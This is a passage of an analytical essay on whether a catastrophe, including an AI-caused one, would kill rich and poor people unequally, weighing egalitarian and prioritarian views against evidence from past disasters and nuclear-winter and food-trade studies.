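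Equalising risks can also make large disasters more likely. In *Equity and Public Risk* (1980), Ralph Keeney shows that a preference for equal risks conflicts with an aversion to catastrophe. Someone averse to catastrophe prefers, among options with the same expected number of deaths, the one less likely to kill many people at once. The theorem assumes that people's risks are independent, meaning that one person's death doesn't change anyone else's chance of dying.

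Equalizing two people's independent risks of death, while keeping the expected number of deaths the same, makes it more likely that both die and more likely that both survive. Suppose one person has a 1/2 chance of dying and the other a 1/4 chance. If the risks are independent, both die with probability 8/64 and both survive with probability 24/64. Shifting some of the risk so that each has a 3/8 chance of dying keeps the expected number of deaths at 3/4. But if the risks remain independent, the probability that both die rises to 9/64, and the probability that both survive rises to 25/64. In general, moving an amount of risk d from a person with risk p₁ to a person with a lower risk p₂ raises the probability that both die by d(p₁ − p₂ − d). This is positive as long as the transfer doesn't reverse which of them is in more danger.

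Independence is a poor assumption for most of the disasters considered here, since a virus or a failed power grid endangers many people at once. Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017), in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, extend the theorem to risks that depend on one another. Two of their cases again give each person a 3/8 chance of death:

- With a shared fate, both people die with probability 3/8, and neither dies with probability 5/8.
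- With separate deaths, exactly one person dies with probability 6/8, and neither dies with probability 2/8. They never die together.

Both cases have more equal risks than the original 1/2 and 1/4. The case with a shared fate is also more catastrophic than the original, as Keeney's result would suggest. But the case with separate deaths is less catastrophic, so it has both more equal risks and a lower chance of catastrophe.

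For two people, Bernard and colleagues prove that the conflict holds whenever equalising the risks leaves the correlation between them unchanged or raises it. It disappears if the correlation falls far enough, in this example below about −0.07. With more people, the correlations between pairs don't settle whether the conflict holds, because they don't determine how many people die together. Bernard and colleagues also mention that a better car navigation system might narrow the difference in risk between good and bad drivers while making their risks more dependent, since a software bug could make every car crash on the same day. Shared AI systems could have the same effect.

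Egalitarians who value equal outcomes favour a shared fate. Gajdos and colleagues describe a sinking boat with four passengers and a lifeboat built for two. The passengers can draw lots for the two places, or all climb in with a 50% chance that the lifeboat sinks. Each has a 50% chance of dying either way. People who want to avoid the catastrophe of all four dying will draw lots, while people who think it fairer to live or die together will all climb in.

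The formula for W supports climbing in. In the two-person cases, expected average welfare is 5h/8 whether the deaths are shared or separate. But if we calculate W for each possible outcome and then take the expected value, we get 5h/8 for the shared fate and (5/8 − 3λ/16)h for separate deaths. A telic egalitarian who judges by outcomes therefore prefers a 3/8 chance that both people die to an option in which at least one always survives.

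Applied to all of humanity, the same reasoning would favour a 50% chance that everyone dies over the certain death of half. This is consistent with the earlier result, because W still ranks any survival above certain extinction when λ is 1 or less. But equality of outcome, taken alone, can be a reason to risk extinction. An egalitarian who also values later generations would have a strong reason to refuse that risk.

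### Priority for the worse off

Prioritarians look at how much welfare each person has had and don't compare the dead with the living. In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, Temkin points out that prioritarianism can't explain why some egalitarians feel guilt or shame about being better off than others. By the same reasoning, a prioritarian who survived a disaster could regret that others died young but would have no reason to regret having fared better than them.

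One simple way to apply the view is to value each life at the logarithm of its lifetime welfare, so that equal proportional losses count equally. Cutting someone's lifetime welfare from 40 units to 20 then counts as a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. Cutting it from 80 to 60 also removes 20 units, but counts as a loss of only ln(4/3), or about 0.29. A cut from 80 to 40 counts as 0.69, the same as the cut from 40 to 20, because both halve the person's lifetime welfare. This method works only for whole lives, because if we counted only remaining years, everyone who died would be at zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

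With these weights, prioritarians can object to unequal survival only if death takes a larger proportion of lifetime welfare from the poor than from the rich. It does in the earlier illustration, where everyone has 30 units to come, so death cuts a poorer person's lifetime total from 50 to 20 and a richer person's from 70 to 40. If the richer half survives, the outcome is as good as one in which everyone has a lifetime total of about 37. The equivalent total is about 41 if survival is random and about 45 if the poorer half survives.

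But wealth may improve the future as much as it improved the past. Suppose poorer people have 20 units behind them and 20 ahead, and richer people have 40 behind them and 40 ahead. Death then halves every victim's lifetime total, and all three patterns of survival are as good as everyone having a lifetime total of 40. Prioritarians who give even more weight to the worse off would still think it worst to save the richer half, while those who give less would think it best, because richer people have more to lose.

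The same issue arises in safety policy. Adler, Hammitt and Treich (2013), in *The Social Value of Mortality Risk Reduction*, show that for a utilitarian, reducing a person's risk of death is worth more if the person is wealthier, whereas for a prioritarian it need not be. They also distinguish prioritarians who apply their weights to people's prospects from those who apply them to results. If the weights apply to prospects, reducing a high risk matters more than reducing a low risk by the same amount, so equal risks are better. If they apply to results, the simplest form of the theory has no such preference. Neither version is averse to catastrophe, since both are indifferent between the shared fate and the separate deaths.

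### Survival without wrongdoing

Deontic egalitarians object to inequality only when it results from an unjust act, and a disaster doesn't always involve one. Some Dance of Reason readers doubted that survivors had wronged anyone. One observed that if 1% of people survive, somebody has to be in that 1%, so what matters is how they got there. Survivors who cheated others out of a place acted wrongly, but if the survivors' advantage came from countless permissible decisions by billions of people, it is much less clear that anything needs to be put right.

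Ayala-López replied that an unfair hierarchy is wrong even if every survivor behaves well. Small decisions can also add up to a wrong, as when people buy food and clothes from industries that oppress their workers. Ayala-López treated who is responsible, and what they are obliged to do, as a separate question.

This reply combines two objections. If the survivors owe their position to the exploitation of others, the injustice happened before the disaster and would have been objectionable without it, though the disaster makes its consequences far worse. If there was no exploitation, the objection is to the state of affairs itself, which is close to telic egalitarianism. One reader made this point by saying that only actions can be wrong, but a situation can be very bad even when nobody has acted wrongly.

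Another reader compared two disasters. In one, people see a cataclysm coming and protect the rich and powerful first. In the other, a cataclysm happens to kill everyone except the people on a luxury liner. This reader found it regrettable that mostly privileged people go on cruises, but thought society should deal with that regardless of any apocalypse, and would always choose the liner disaster over extinction. A deontic egalitarian can agree and still condemn protecting the rich and powerful first.

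The charge of injustice is strongest against people who create the danger or have a duty to protect others from it. An official who warns friends before the public treats the public unjustly. So does a company that builds a dangerous AI system and arranges protection only for its own staff. Neither complaint depends on how many people die, so neither belongs in a formula like W.

### Should egalitarians give up telic egalitarianism?

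Of the views considered here, only telic egalitarianism treats the gap between the dead and the living as bad in itself. Schmidt (2024) argues in *Egalitarianism across Generations* that egalitarians should abandon this view. He discusses Parfit's question of whether it should trouble us that 13th-century Inca peasants were much worse off than people are now. If inequality is bad in itself wherever it occurs, then inequality between generations is bad too, and people alive today have some reason to make themselves worse off just to narrow the gap with past generations.

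Defenders can reply that other values outweigh this reason, so Schmidt offers a harder case. In it, people alive today fall into two groups, and one could lower the other's welfare from 70 to 50. This would create inequality among the living but bring the harmed group closer to earlier generations, who were even worse off. If there were enough poor generations in the past, the change would reduce overall inequality on most measures. But harming living people to bring their welfare closer to that of the dead doesn't look like an egalitarian policy.

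Telic egalitarians could try to restrict the comparison, but Schmidt finds a problem with each restriction:

- They could give less weight to inequality between generations that are further apart. A gap between us and the next generation would then count, while a much larger gap between us and a very distant generation would count for nothing.
- They could compare only people who live at the same time. But the date of a person's birth is as arbitrary as the place. Special relativity adds the difficulty that people on Earth and people on a very fast spaceship could disagree about whether their lives overlap.
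- They could leave out past generations. The most equal plan would then change as time passed, because each generation would drop out of the comparison in turn.

Schmidt then discusses what he calls the Infectiousness Objection. In an example from Thomas Nagel, parents must choose between moving to the city, which would help their disabled child, and moving to the suburbs, which would help their other child more. Many people think the disabled child's interests deserve extra weight, and telic egalitarianism seems to explain why. But if the comparison includes everyone who ever lives, the difference between the two children becomes negligible among billions of other people, and the theory can't explain the judgements that made it attractive.

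Schmidt writes about generations, but his objection also applies to disasters. Counting the dead solved the mortality paradox, and a telic egalitarian has no obvious reason to count only the disaster's victims. Suppose that for every living person there are ten dead ancestors, each with a lifetime total of 20, and that everyone alive would have reached 60. A disaster then kills half of the living, leaving them with lifetime totals of 20. Among those alive when it began, half the average gap rises from 0 to 10. Among everyone who has ever lived, it falls from about 3.3 to 1.7, because the victims end up with the same total as most people in history. A telic egalitarian who counted everyone would have to say that the disaster had reduced inequality.

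Some telic egalitarians accept that inequality in the distant past matters. Temkin thinks an egalitarian can condemn the gap between clan leaders and their servants as unfair even if she herself is much better off than any clan leader was. Schmidt replies that few people find gaps between distant generations intuitively unjust, and that someone can regret the Incas' poverty simply because their lives could have been better.

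He leaves open the alternative view that inequality is bad in itself only between people who share institutions. This view would cover a disaster within one country, since its victims and survivors lived under the same government, whereas the Incas shared no government with us. It would support a much weaker objection to unequal survival between countries. Its defenders would also have to explain why inequality is bad in itself between people who share institutions but not between people who don't.

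If Schmidt is right, the λ term drops out of W, and the point at which inequality between the dead and the living peaks no longer matters morally. His argument does not affect the deontic and prioritarian objections. He also thinks that relational and instrumental reasons can support most of the conclusions that egalitarians wanted the telic view to support.

Relational egalitarians can't object to the gap between the dead and the survivors as such, because the two groups no longer have relations. They can object to how people were treated before the disaster. Following the philosopher Tim Scanlon, Schmidt says that the quality of policing people receive should not normally depend on their race or income, because public institutions should treat citizens as equals. The same principle would apply to public warnings, evacuation and rescue. Relational egalitarians can also object to what comes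 afterwards, if some survivors dominate others. Schmidt explicitly counts inequality within future generations as a concern, and he criticises climate models that consider only a generation's average or total consumption.

The instrumental reasons for objecting to inequality concern its effects. Schmidt cites evidence that doubling a person's income raises life satisfaction by about 0.3 points, whatever the starting income. An extra $100,000 a year can double one income of $100,000 or twenty incomes of $5,000, so it does about twenty times as much good among the poorer people. Spending on protection may work similarly, if money that makes well-protected people slightly safer could save many more lives elsewhere. A utilitarian would accept this argument too.

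How much these reasons count against an AI disaster with survivors depends on the facts. Instrumental reasons apply only if a fairer distribution of protection would save more people or lead to a better society. Relational reasons apply only if institutions protected some people as though they mattered more, or if the survivors go on to live as superiors and inferiors. If wealth and rank had little influence on who lived, and the survivors soon lived as equals, an egalitarian who accepted Schmidt's conclusion would have little special reason to fear such a disaster.

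## Have richer people been likelier to survive past disasters?

In most past disasters with good records, richer people were more likely to survive, but their advantage ranged from several-fold to none. Most of the evidence compares countries, which tests Ayala-López's claim about social advantage only indirectly. A country's death rate can be low because everyone there is fairly safe, or high even though its elite is unharmed.

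### Rich and poor countries

In *The Death Toll from Natural Disasters*, Kahn (2005) analysed yearly disaster deaths in 73 countries from 1980 to 2002. Richer countries had no fewer natural disasters than poorer ones, but fewer of their people died. Democracies and countries with better institutions also lost fewer people. Rich countries tend to be democratic and well run, so good government may explain some of the apparent effect of wealth.

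Kahn also found fewer deaths in ethnically diverse countries, contrary to theory. Yamamura (2012), in a comment on *The Death Toll from Natural Disasters*, repeated the analysis using both fractionalisation (the chance that two random residents belong to different groups) and polarisation (which is highest when a population splits into two equal blocs). Deaths were higher in polarised countries but not in fractionalised ones. Perhaps rival blocs are unwilling to pay for each other's protection.

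The United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction estimates in *Economic losses, poverty & disasters* that disasters since 2000 killed an average of 130 people per million living in the affected areas of low-income countries and 18 per million in high-income countries, a sevenfold difference in the risk of death. But 99.987% of the people exposed in low-income countries survived, as did 99.998% in high-income countries, so these disasters hardly changed the ratio of rich to poor people among the living.

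The 1918 influenza was far more severe. In *Estimation of potential global pandemic influenza mortality*, Murray, Lopez and colleagues (2006) calculated excess mortality, the deaths above the number expected in normal years, for every country with good death registration for 1918–20. It varied more than 30-fold between countries. Income per head explained a large part of the variation in a regression that also included distance from the equator.

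Their model predicts that a similar virus would have killed 62 million people in the world of 2004, about 1% of humanity, with 96% of the deaths in the developing world. Roughly four-fifths of people lived there, so each would have been five to six times as likely to die as someone in a developed country. CIDRAP's *Study: 1918-like pandemic now would kill 62 million* reports that the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson questioned the assumed link between income and mortality. He noted that it implies a death rate in rich countries only a third of their 1918 rate, which he called "perhaps a rather optimistic conclusion".

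### Why raw COVID-19 counts mislead

Official counts make COVID-19 look as if it mainly killed people in rich countries. In *COVID-19 Mortality and Progress Toward Vaccinating Older Adults*, Wong, Brooks and colleagues compare the deaths that governments reported in 2020 and 2021 with the World Health Organization's modelled estimates of excess deaths, both as yearly rates per 100,000 people aged 60 or over.

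| Country income group | Reported deaths | Estimated excess deaths |
|---|---|---|
| High | 183 | 308 |
| Upper-middle | 89 | 423 |
| Lower-middle | 24 | 1,039 |
| Low | 1 | 752 |

Based on reported COVID-19 deaths, an older person in a high-income country was 183 times as likely to die as one in a low-income country. Based on estimates of excess deaths, however, the risk was about two and a half times as high in the low-income country. The poorest countries submitted only 28% of the expected weekly reports. In Zambia, one team tested the bodies of people who had died with symptoms and found that the national registry had recorded only one in ten of the confirmed COVID-19 deaths.

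Shares of the global death toll are misleading too. The Pan American Health Organization's *14.9 million excess deaths associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* attributes only 4% of those deaths to low-income countries and 15% to high-income ones. But far fewer people live in low-income countries, and a smaller share of them are old.

Age matters because COVID-19 was many times deadlier for old people than for young people. Rickards and Kilpatrick (2023), in *Age-specific SARS-CoV-2 infection fatality rates*, estimated that in New York City in spring 2020 it killed 0.06% of infected people aged 18 to 45 and 4.7% of those over 75. A young population can therefore keep the fatality rate low even where medical care is poor. Ghisolfi, Almås and colleagues (2020), in *Predicted COVID-19 fatality rates*, took fatality rates from rich countries and adjusted them for each region's mix of ages, sexes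 and existing illnesses. They predicted that the virus would kill 0.11% of infected people in western sub-Saharan Africa and 1.07% in high-income Asia Pacific. They regarded the predictions for poorer regions as lower bounds, because the underlying rates came from places with advanced hospitals.

A fairer comparison looks at infected people of the same age. In *Assessing the burden of COVID-19 in developing countries* (2022), Andrew Levin of Dartmouth College, Owusu-Boaitey and colleagues matched death records to antibody surveys of representative samples, which show how many people had caught the virus. At a given age, infection was about twice as deadly in developing countries as in high-income ones. Quartz's *Covid was twice as deadly in poor countries* puts the ratio at about 1.7 for people aged 60 or more and much higher for the young. Across all ages, though, the median share of infected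 people who died in developing countries was about 0.5%, much the same as in rich countries, because younger populations roughly offset worse access to care.

Older people in developing countries were also about as likely as younger adults to catch COVID-19, whereas in rich countries they were much less likely to. Brookings' *COVID-19 is a developing country pandemic* suggests that more infections and higher fatality rates may together have cancelled out the whole advantage of a young population.

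The largest study of the question, *Variation in the COVID-19 infection–fatality ratio* (2022), suggests that infected people in richer countries were not likelier to survive. It used 2,073 antibody surveys from 53 countries and adjusted the results to a common age distribution. In July 2020, fatality was highest in Peru, Portugal, Oman, Spain and Mexico, and generally lowest in Asia and sub-Saharan Africa.

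Andrew Levin's team relied on recorded deaths, while the larger study used modelled totals. In the 2021 version of their paper, Levin and colleagues report a median fatality rate of 0.5% in developing countries with satisfactory death reporting and 0.05% in the others, a tenfold gap that suggests many deaths went unrecorded. The larger study also extended its results to 190 countries using predictors such as obesity and the quality of health care, so its low figures for Africa are less secure than its figures for Spain. But the high rates in Spain and Portugal are hard to dismiss, and one likely cause is the spread of the virus through care homes. It is reasonable, though not settled, to estimate that living in a poorer country doubled an infected person's risk of death at a given age.

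### Two ships and a tsunami

Shipwrecks come closer to testing the premise, because rich and poor passengers face the same danger at the same time. The Titanic took 2 hours and 40 minutes to sink in April 1912, without enough lifeboats for everyone. The British inquiry's figures give these survival rates:

| Class | Men | Women | Children | All passengers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 33% | 97% | 100% | 62% |
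| Second | 8% | 86% | 100% | 41% |
| Third | 16% | 46% | 34% | 25% |

Survival rates differed between classes partly because third class had a higher proportion of men and the crew put women and children into the boats first. But if third class had contained the same mix of men, women and children as first class, its survival rate would have risen only from 25% to about 30%. The crew did no better than third class. Of the 724 crew members from the Southampton area, 175 (24%) survived, according to *‘We Often Forget It Was a Disaster’*, an article about teaching the disaster in the city's schools.

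On the Titanic, sex mattered at least as much as class, since women in third class were more likely to survive than men in first. Men in second class were less likely to survive than men in third, so survival did not rise steadily with ticket price.

The Lusitania, which a German submarine torpedoed in 1915, lost a similar proportion of the people on board as the Titanic, but it sank in 18 minutes. The economists Bruno Frey, David Savage and Benno Torgler found that first-class passengers on the Lusitania had no advantage, and that young, fit adults were the most likely to survive. They think the Titanic sank slowly enough for social rank and the rule of women and children first to affect who survived, while people on the Lusitania only had time to flee.

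The 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami also struck quickly. Frankenberg, Gillespie and colleagues (2011), in *Mortality, the Family and the Indian Ocean Tsunami*, used a survey that interviewed a representative sample of people in Aceh and North Sumatra before the tsunami and traced them afterwards. Socio-economic position mattered relatively little to survival. Children, older adults and women were the least likely to survive, and physical strength seems to have helped.

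This finding can be true even though HealthDay's *Poor Suffer Most When Natural Disaster Strikes* (2006) cites Columbia University researchers' finding that the large majority of the tsunami's victims were relatively poor, many of them subsistence fishermen. Poverty can put people in the path of a wave even if money makes little difference once the water arrives. The victims' poverty alone is also weak evidence that poorer people were likelier to die, since most people on those coasts were poor.

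### How advantage saves lives

People's exposure to a disaster depends heavily on where they live and what their home is like. Jones (2023) points out in *Beyond 'Error and Terror'* that coastal flooding in Britain threatens deprived communities more than others, partly because many of them are in former industrial ports and declining resorts. After a heatwave killed more than 700 people in Chicago in July 1995, Jan Semenza and colleagues compared 339 of the dead with living people of similar age from the same neighbourhoods. The odds of death were about 70% lower for people with a working air conditioner and more than four times as high for people on the top floor of a building.

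Prior health had an even larger effect there. People confined to bed by illness had more than five times the odds of dying. Poorer people are more often ill, so health usually adds to the advantage of wealth. But it can also reduce that advantage, because rich countries have more old people and often more people with obesity, and COVID-19 was dangerous to both groups.

Warnings help only people who receive them and can act on them. The Titanic inquiry rejected the charge that the crew had deliberately kept third-class passengers from the boats. It attributed their losses partly to their reluctance to leave the ship and their luggage, and partly to their quarters being at the ends of the ship, far from the boats. Buying a cheaper ticket could therefore make a passenger more likely to die without anyone intending it, which is the kind of case Ayala-López had in mind.

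People who can leave a disaster area are safer than those who can't. In Chicago, access to transport was associated with about the same reduction in the odds of death as having an air conditioner. Some people can also stay and pay for protection. Jones describes private firefighters protecting the homes of very wealthy Californians during the wildfires of 2018 to 2020, while prison inmates made up part of the public firefighting force.

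Poverty did not always bring these disadvantages. Latinos made up about a quarter of Chicago's population and had high rates of poverty, but the sociologist Eric Klinenberg found that they accounted for only 2% of the heat deaths. Their relative youth probably helped. Klinenberg also credits their busy neighbourhoods, where older people had reasons to go out and others noticed if they didn't.

Medical care probably explains much of the difference in COVID-19 deaths between people of the same age. The median fatality rate across countries fell by about a third between April 2020 and January 2021, before vaccines could have had much effect, which suggests that treatment improved. Places without oxygen or intensive care could benefit less from these improvements. Rich countries also got vaccines first.

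In a famine, the crucial advantage is being able to buy food. In *Poverty and Famines* (1981), the economist Amartya Sen argued that people starve when they lose their "entitlement" to food, meaning what they can grow, buy with their earnings or claim from others. This can happen without a great shortage. In the Bengal famine of 1943, which killed up to 3 million people, Sen calculated that the food supply was only about 5% below the average of the previous five years, and 13% higher than in 1941, when there was no famine. But wartime demand had driven up the price of rice much faster than rural wages. Farm labourers and fishermen starved, while many workers in Calcutta had access to subsidised food. Critics such as Peter Bowbrick argue that Sen underestimated the shortage. That dispute matters less for the link between wealth and survival, because a real shortage also raises prices, and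 the poorest are again the first who can't pay.

### Does the advantage shrink as more people die?

When nearly everyone dies, the death rates of rich and poor people must be close, but the rich can still make up most of the survivors. This would happen if half of a population were rich, half were poor, and a poor person always had twice a rich person's odds of dying (the chance of dying divided by the chance of living).

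| Severity q | Rich who die | Poor who die | Rich people's share of survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.67% | 1.33% | 50.2% |
| 0.5 | 41.4% | 58.6% | 58.6% |
| 0.99 | 98.7% | 99.3% | 66.5% |

At q = 0.01, a poor person is twice as likely to die as a rich person, but the mix of rich and poor among survivors is almost the same as in the population. At q = 0.99, two-thirds of the survivors are rich, even though the death rates differ by less than one percentage point. The gap was larger on the Titanic, where the odds of dying were about five times as high in third class as in first. With that odds ratio, the rich would make up about 83% of the survivors at q = 0.99.

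The table assumes that the advantage in odds stays the same as disasters get worse, which is uncertain. The Black Death is the usual example of a disaster that ignored rank. It killed King Alfonso XI of Castile and, in 1349 alone, two men chosen to be archbishop of Canterbury. Still, the historian Josiah Russell estimated from English estate records that about 27% of the great landholders who held their land directly from the king had died, and estimates for villagers are usually 40% or more. If those rough figures are right, the odds of death for a villager were about twice those for a great landholder, even in an epidemic that killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's people. (Its effect on the wages and wealth of those who lived is a separate matter.)

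High severity alone doesn't seem to remove richer people's advantage. The two ships had similar death rates, but class affected survival only on the one that sank slowly. The same could be true of an AI-assisted pandemic. If the disease spread visibly, people with money and second homes would have time to isolate themselves, but in a stealth pandemic they would probably learn of the danger too late.

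Some advantages of wealth would also disappear in a worse disaster. Being able to pay for treatment doesn't help once hospitals have stopped working, and money can't buy food if nobody will sell any. Being far from the danger and already having supplies would still help, but the people in that position aren't always rich. A farmer with a well and a full grain store might outlive a much wealthier person in a city that has lost its power and water.

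We can't tell from past disasters how these effects would balance, because none was nearly as severe as the AI disasters considered here. The 1918 influenza killed at most about 5% of humanity, and the Black Death never reached the Americas. These disasters also left people elsewhere who could help or trade with the survivors. For example, the liner Carpathia reached the Titanic's lifeboats within a few hours. If a disaster struck every country at once, survivors might have to live on what was already around them. In models of nuclear winter, their chances depend heavily on which country they are in.

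## Where would people be likeliest to survive a global disaster?

The safest place depends on the disaster. Soot from a nuclear war would ruin harvests across North America and Europe but do far less damage in Australia. A long power outage would hurt farmers who rely on fertiliser and diesel more than farmers who use neither, and a pandemic might never reach an island that closed its borders in time. *No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 152 documents on seven global hazards and found no place that would be resilient to all of them, though Australia came closest. The ranking is rough because it counts how often a country's strengths come up in the literature, which favours countries that researchers have studied a lot.

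### Nuclear war and famine

Most deaths from a large nuclear war could come from hunger, many of them in countries where no bombs fell. Soot from burning cities would rise into the upper atmosphere, spread around the world and block sunlight for years. In 2022 a team led by Lili Xia at Rutgers University used linked models of the climate, crops and fisheries to estimate the effects of six amounts of soot. The five smaller amounts, from 5 to 47 million tonnes, represent wars between India and Pakistan, and the largest, 150 million tonnes, represents a war between Russia and the United States and its allies.

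With 5 million tonnes of soot, cropland would cool by up to 1.5°C and the main crops would yield about 7% fewer calories over the first five years. With 150 million tonnes, cropland would cool by up to 14.8°C, and yields would be about 90% lower three to four years after the war.

To estimate deaths, the team assumed that people eat all stored food in the first year, that international food trade stops, and that half the grain now fed to animals goes to people instead. Each country then gives 1,911 calories a day to as many people as it can, and everyone else gets nothing.

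| Soot (million tonnes) | Deaths from the bombs | People without food by the end of year 2 | Share of population without food |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 27 million | 255 million | 4% |
| 27 | 97 million | 1.4 billion | 21% |
| 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion | 37% |
| 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion | 80% |

The shares are of the 6.7 billion people in the team's 2010 data, so the severity of the worst case is about 0.8. Dividing 5 billion deaths by today's population would give 0.6.

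Much of the death toll depends on how governments respond. If the world shared its food equally, ate all the grain now fed to animals and wasted no food at home, there would be enough for everyone even after a war that produced 47 million tonnes of soot. Without those measures, 2.5 billion people would starve after the same war.

With 150 million tonnes, sharing could no longer save everyone. The world's food would average roughly 650 calories per person, about a third of the survival ration, so dividing it equally would starve everybody. Only unequal rations would let anyone live, but governments could still give people equal chances by drawing lots for full rations.

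The losses differ greatly between countries. These are the changes in available food calories in the second year, again with no trade and half of animal feed going to people:

| Country | 47 million tonnes of soot | 150 million tonnes of soot |
|---|---|---|
| United States | −78.9% | −99.1% |
| Russia | −88.7% | −99.0% |
| China | −81.5% | −99.6% |
| United Kingdom | −72.1% | −94.4% |
| France | +10.8% | −99.0% |
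| Pakistan | −16.0% | −83.6% |
| India | −17.8% | −65.0% |
| World | −36.7% | −77.1% |

France gains in the smaller war because switching animal feed to people more than makes up for the lost harvest.

In the worst case, people in some poor countries would be much likelier to survive than people in rich ones. Americans would have 0.9% of their food left, and Indians would have 35%. Even if Americans had started with twice as much food as they needed to survive, the remainder would keep fewer than 2% of them alive. If Indians had started with just enough to survive, the remainder would feed 35% of them. An Indian would then be nearly twenty times as likely to survive the famine as an American. But poverty itself gives no protection, and African and Middle Eastern countries that import much of their food would also suffer severely if trade stopped.

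Xia's team used one climate model, one crop model and one fishery model, and left out adaptations such as planting hardier crops or making food without sunlight. The amount of soot is also in dispute. The New Zealand researchers Boyd and Wilson cite an estimate that a war between the United States and Russia would produce about 30 million tonnes, with a plausible range of 14 to 66. At 30 million tonnes, the famine would be closer to the 27-million-tonne case, in which about 1.4 billion people would starve.

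### Islands that could feed themselves

Boyd and Wilson looked for island nations where an industrial society might outlast a nuclear winter. They applied the crop losses from Xia's team to estimates of how much food each nation produces, and kept those that would still have at least 2,200 calories per person per day. With 150 million tonnes of soot, only five of 38 passed:

- Australia, with 9,483 calories
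- New Zealand, with 4,000
- Iceland, with 3,486
- Vanuatu, with 3,146
- the Solomon Islands, with 2,939.

Together, the five countries could feed about 90 million people besides their own populations, a little over 1% of humanity. Australia alone could feed 85 million of them. These figures come from a preprint, and peer review changed some of the numbers but not the main conclusions.

Boyd and Wilson then ranked the islands on 13 factors, including energy, infrastructure, manufacturing, political stability, education and military spending. Australia came first, New Zealand second and Iceland third. Several of these factors are close to measures of national wealth, so rich countries were likely to do well. Using such factors makes sense if the aim is to preserve industry, but people can survive without industry. Vanuatu and the Solomon Islands passed the food test even though they have little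 manufacturing.

New Zealand ranks high as a place to survive a global disaster, but its advantage is fragile. Its food exports could feed its people nearly four times over in normal conditions, and 1.65 times over in the worst nuclear winter. But most of those exports are dairy products, which depend on imported diesel and fertiliser, daily milk collection and large factories. Boyd and Wilson warn that shortages of refined fuel and spare parts could push the country back to eighteenth-century-style farming, even if it were not bombed.

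Switching to crops that need less processing would be hard. In *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply*, Wilson, Payne and Boyd (2023) calculated that, among frost-resistant crops, a mix of wheat and carrots would feed New Zealand on the least land. But at current production, the country's frost-resistant crops would meet only 74% of its people's food needs without a nuclear winter, and 29% if a nuclear winter cut yields by 61%. Farmers could plant more of these crops only if they still had seed, fuel and working machinery.

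Australia has a much larger food surplus and produces more than three times the energy it uses. But its alliance with the United States might make it a target, and Xia's team expects an influx of refugees into both Australia and New Zealand.

### Losing electricity and industry

*The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) estimates how harvests of maize, rice, soya beans and wheat would change in a long global power cut. It divides the world's farmland into squares about 9 km wide and measures how yields vary with fertiliser, pesticides, irrigation and machinery, after allowing for climate and soil. It then reduces those inputs to what farmers would still have.

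In the first year, farmers would have enough diesel for their machines but only about a tenth of their usual fertiliser and pesticides, and no electric pumps. Yields would fall by 15–37%, depending on the crop. From the second year they would have no diesel, fertiliser or pesticides and would plough with cattle. Yields would then be 35–48% below normal.

Yields would fall most where farming is highly industrialised. In the second phase, they would fall by almost 48% in North America and Oceania and by 44% in Europe and South America, with local losses of up to 75% in places such as Central Europe. Across the two phases, losses would average 32% in Asia and 26% in Africa, where many farmers already use few industrial inputs.

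Oceania therefore goes from one of the safest regions in a nuclear winter to one of the worst hit. But a percentage loss matters less to a country that grows far more than it eats. Australia normally produces almost 13,000 calories per person per day, so a 48% loss would leave about 6,700, three times what its people need. Mauritius, an African island nation, produces about 2,350. Africa's average loss of 26% would reduce that to about 1,740, too little for everyone. This calculation is rough because it applies continental average losses for four crops to each country's whole food supply, but it shows why the review by Jehn and colleagues still lists Australia and New Zealand among the best places for this hazard.

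Africa's apparent resilience is also uncertain. The model overestimates yields where they are already very low, and Moersdorf and colleagues had to drop many African grid squares for lack of data. Their estimate of worldwide losses is probably too low. Many farmers buy seed bred to grow with plenty of fertiliser, and few know how to farm without machines.

The team also assumed that enough transport would keep running to take supplies to farms and food to cities. If it didn't, people in cities could starve even in a country with food to spare.

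Old equipment can be an advantage in a cyberattack. After Russian hackers disrupted the digital controls of Ukraine's grid, operators ran it by hand, which may be impossible on a more modern grid. But a country that can afford good cyber defences might avoid the damage.

### Who would lose imported food

In a separate study, *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes*, Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues (2025) modelled a partial loss of trade, whereas earlier researchers had mostly assumed that trade would either continue as now or stop altogether. They started from 2022 trade in the same four crops and cut each country's exports by the same percentage as its yields. They compared an industrial failure with a nuclear winter caused by 37 million tonnes of soot, which they chose because the median country's wheat yield falls by a similar amount in both.

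After an industrial failure, most countries would lose 20–30% of their wheat imports, though some in Africa and Europe would lose 40–60%. Losses would vary more between countries in a nuclear winter, because Canada, Russia, Ukraine and the United States would have little wheat left to sell. Norway and Mongolia could lose all their wheat imports. China, Türkiye, Indonesia and Egypt would lose the most wheat imports by weight in either disaster.

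Nearly all northern countries would lose most or all of their maize imports in the nuclear winter, while much of South America, Africa and Southeast Asia would keep some of theirs. The rice trade would shrink less because India, the leading exporter, would stay fairly warm. Australia would be the last major wheat exporter, so an Australian export ban would effectively end the world wheat trade.

The assumption about exports is optimistic for importers. Suppose a country grows 100 tonnes of wheat, eats 70 and exports 30, and then loses 30% of its harvest. In the model, it would export 21 tonnes and keep 49 for people who used to eat 70. A government that fed its own people first would keep all 70 tonnes and export none. Moersdorf and colleagues warn that one export ban could lead other governments to impose their own, leaving people hungry even when there is enough food.

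The trade model also leaves out prices, which would rise steeply, allowing rich countries to outbid poor ones for whatever food was for sale. This matters a great deal for Ayala-López's claim that survival would follow social advantage. If trade stopped after a severe nuclear winter, survival would depend largely on where people lived, and Indians would do far better than Americans. If food went to the highest bidder, Americans could buy Indian grain. Each full ration they bought would keep one person alive in the United States instead of one in India, so the total number of survivors would stay the same.

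Trade can therefore help or harm the poor. When there is enough food for everyone, trade can move it to people who would otherwise starve, provided that they or their governments can pay. In a shortage, trade makes survival depend on who can pay, unless governments agree to share food on some other basis.

### Islands and remote communities in a pandemic

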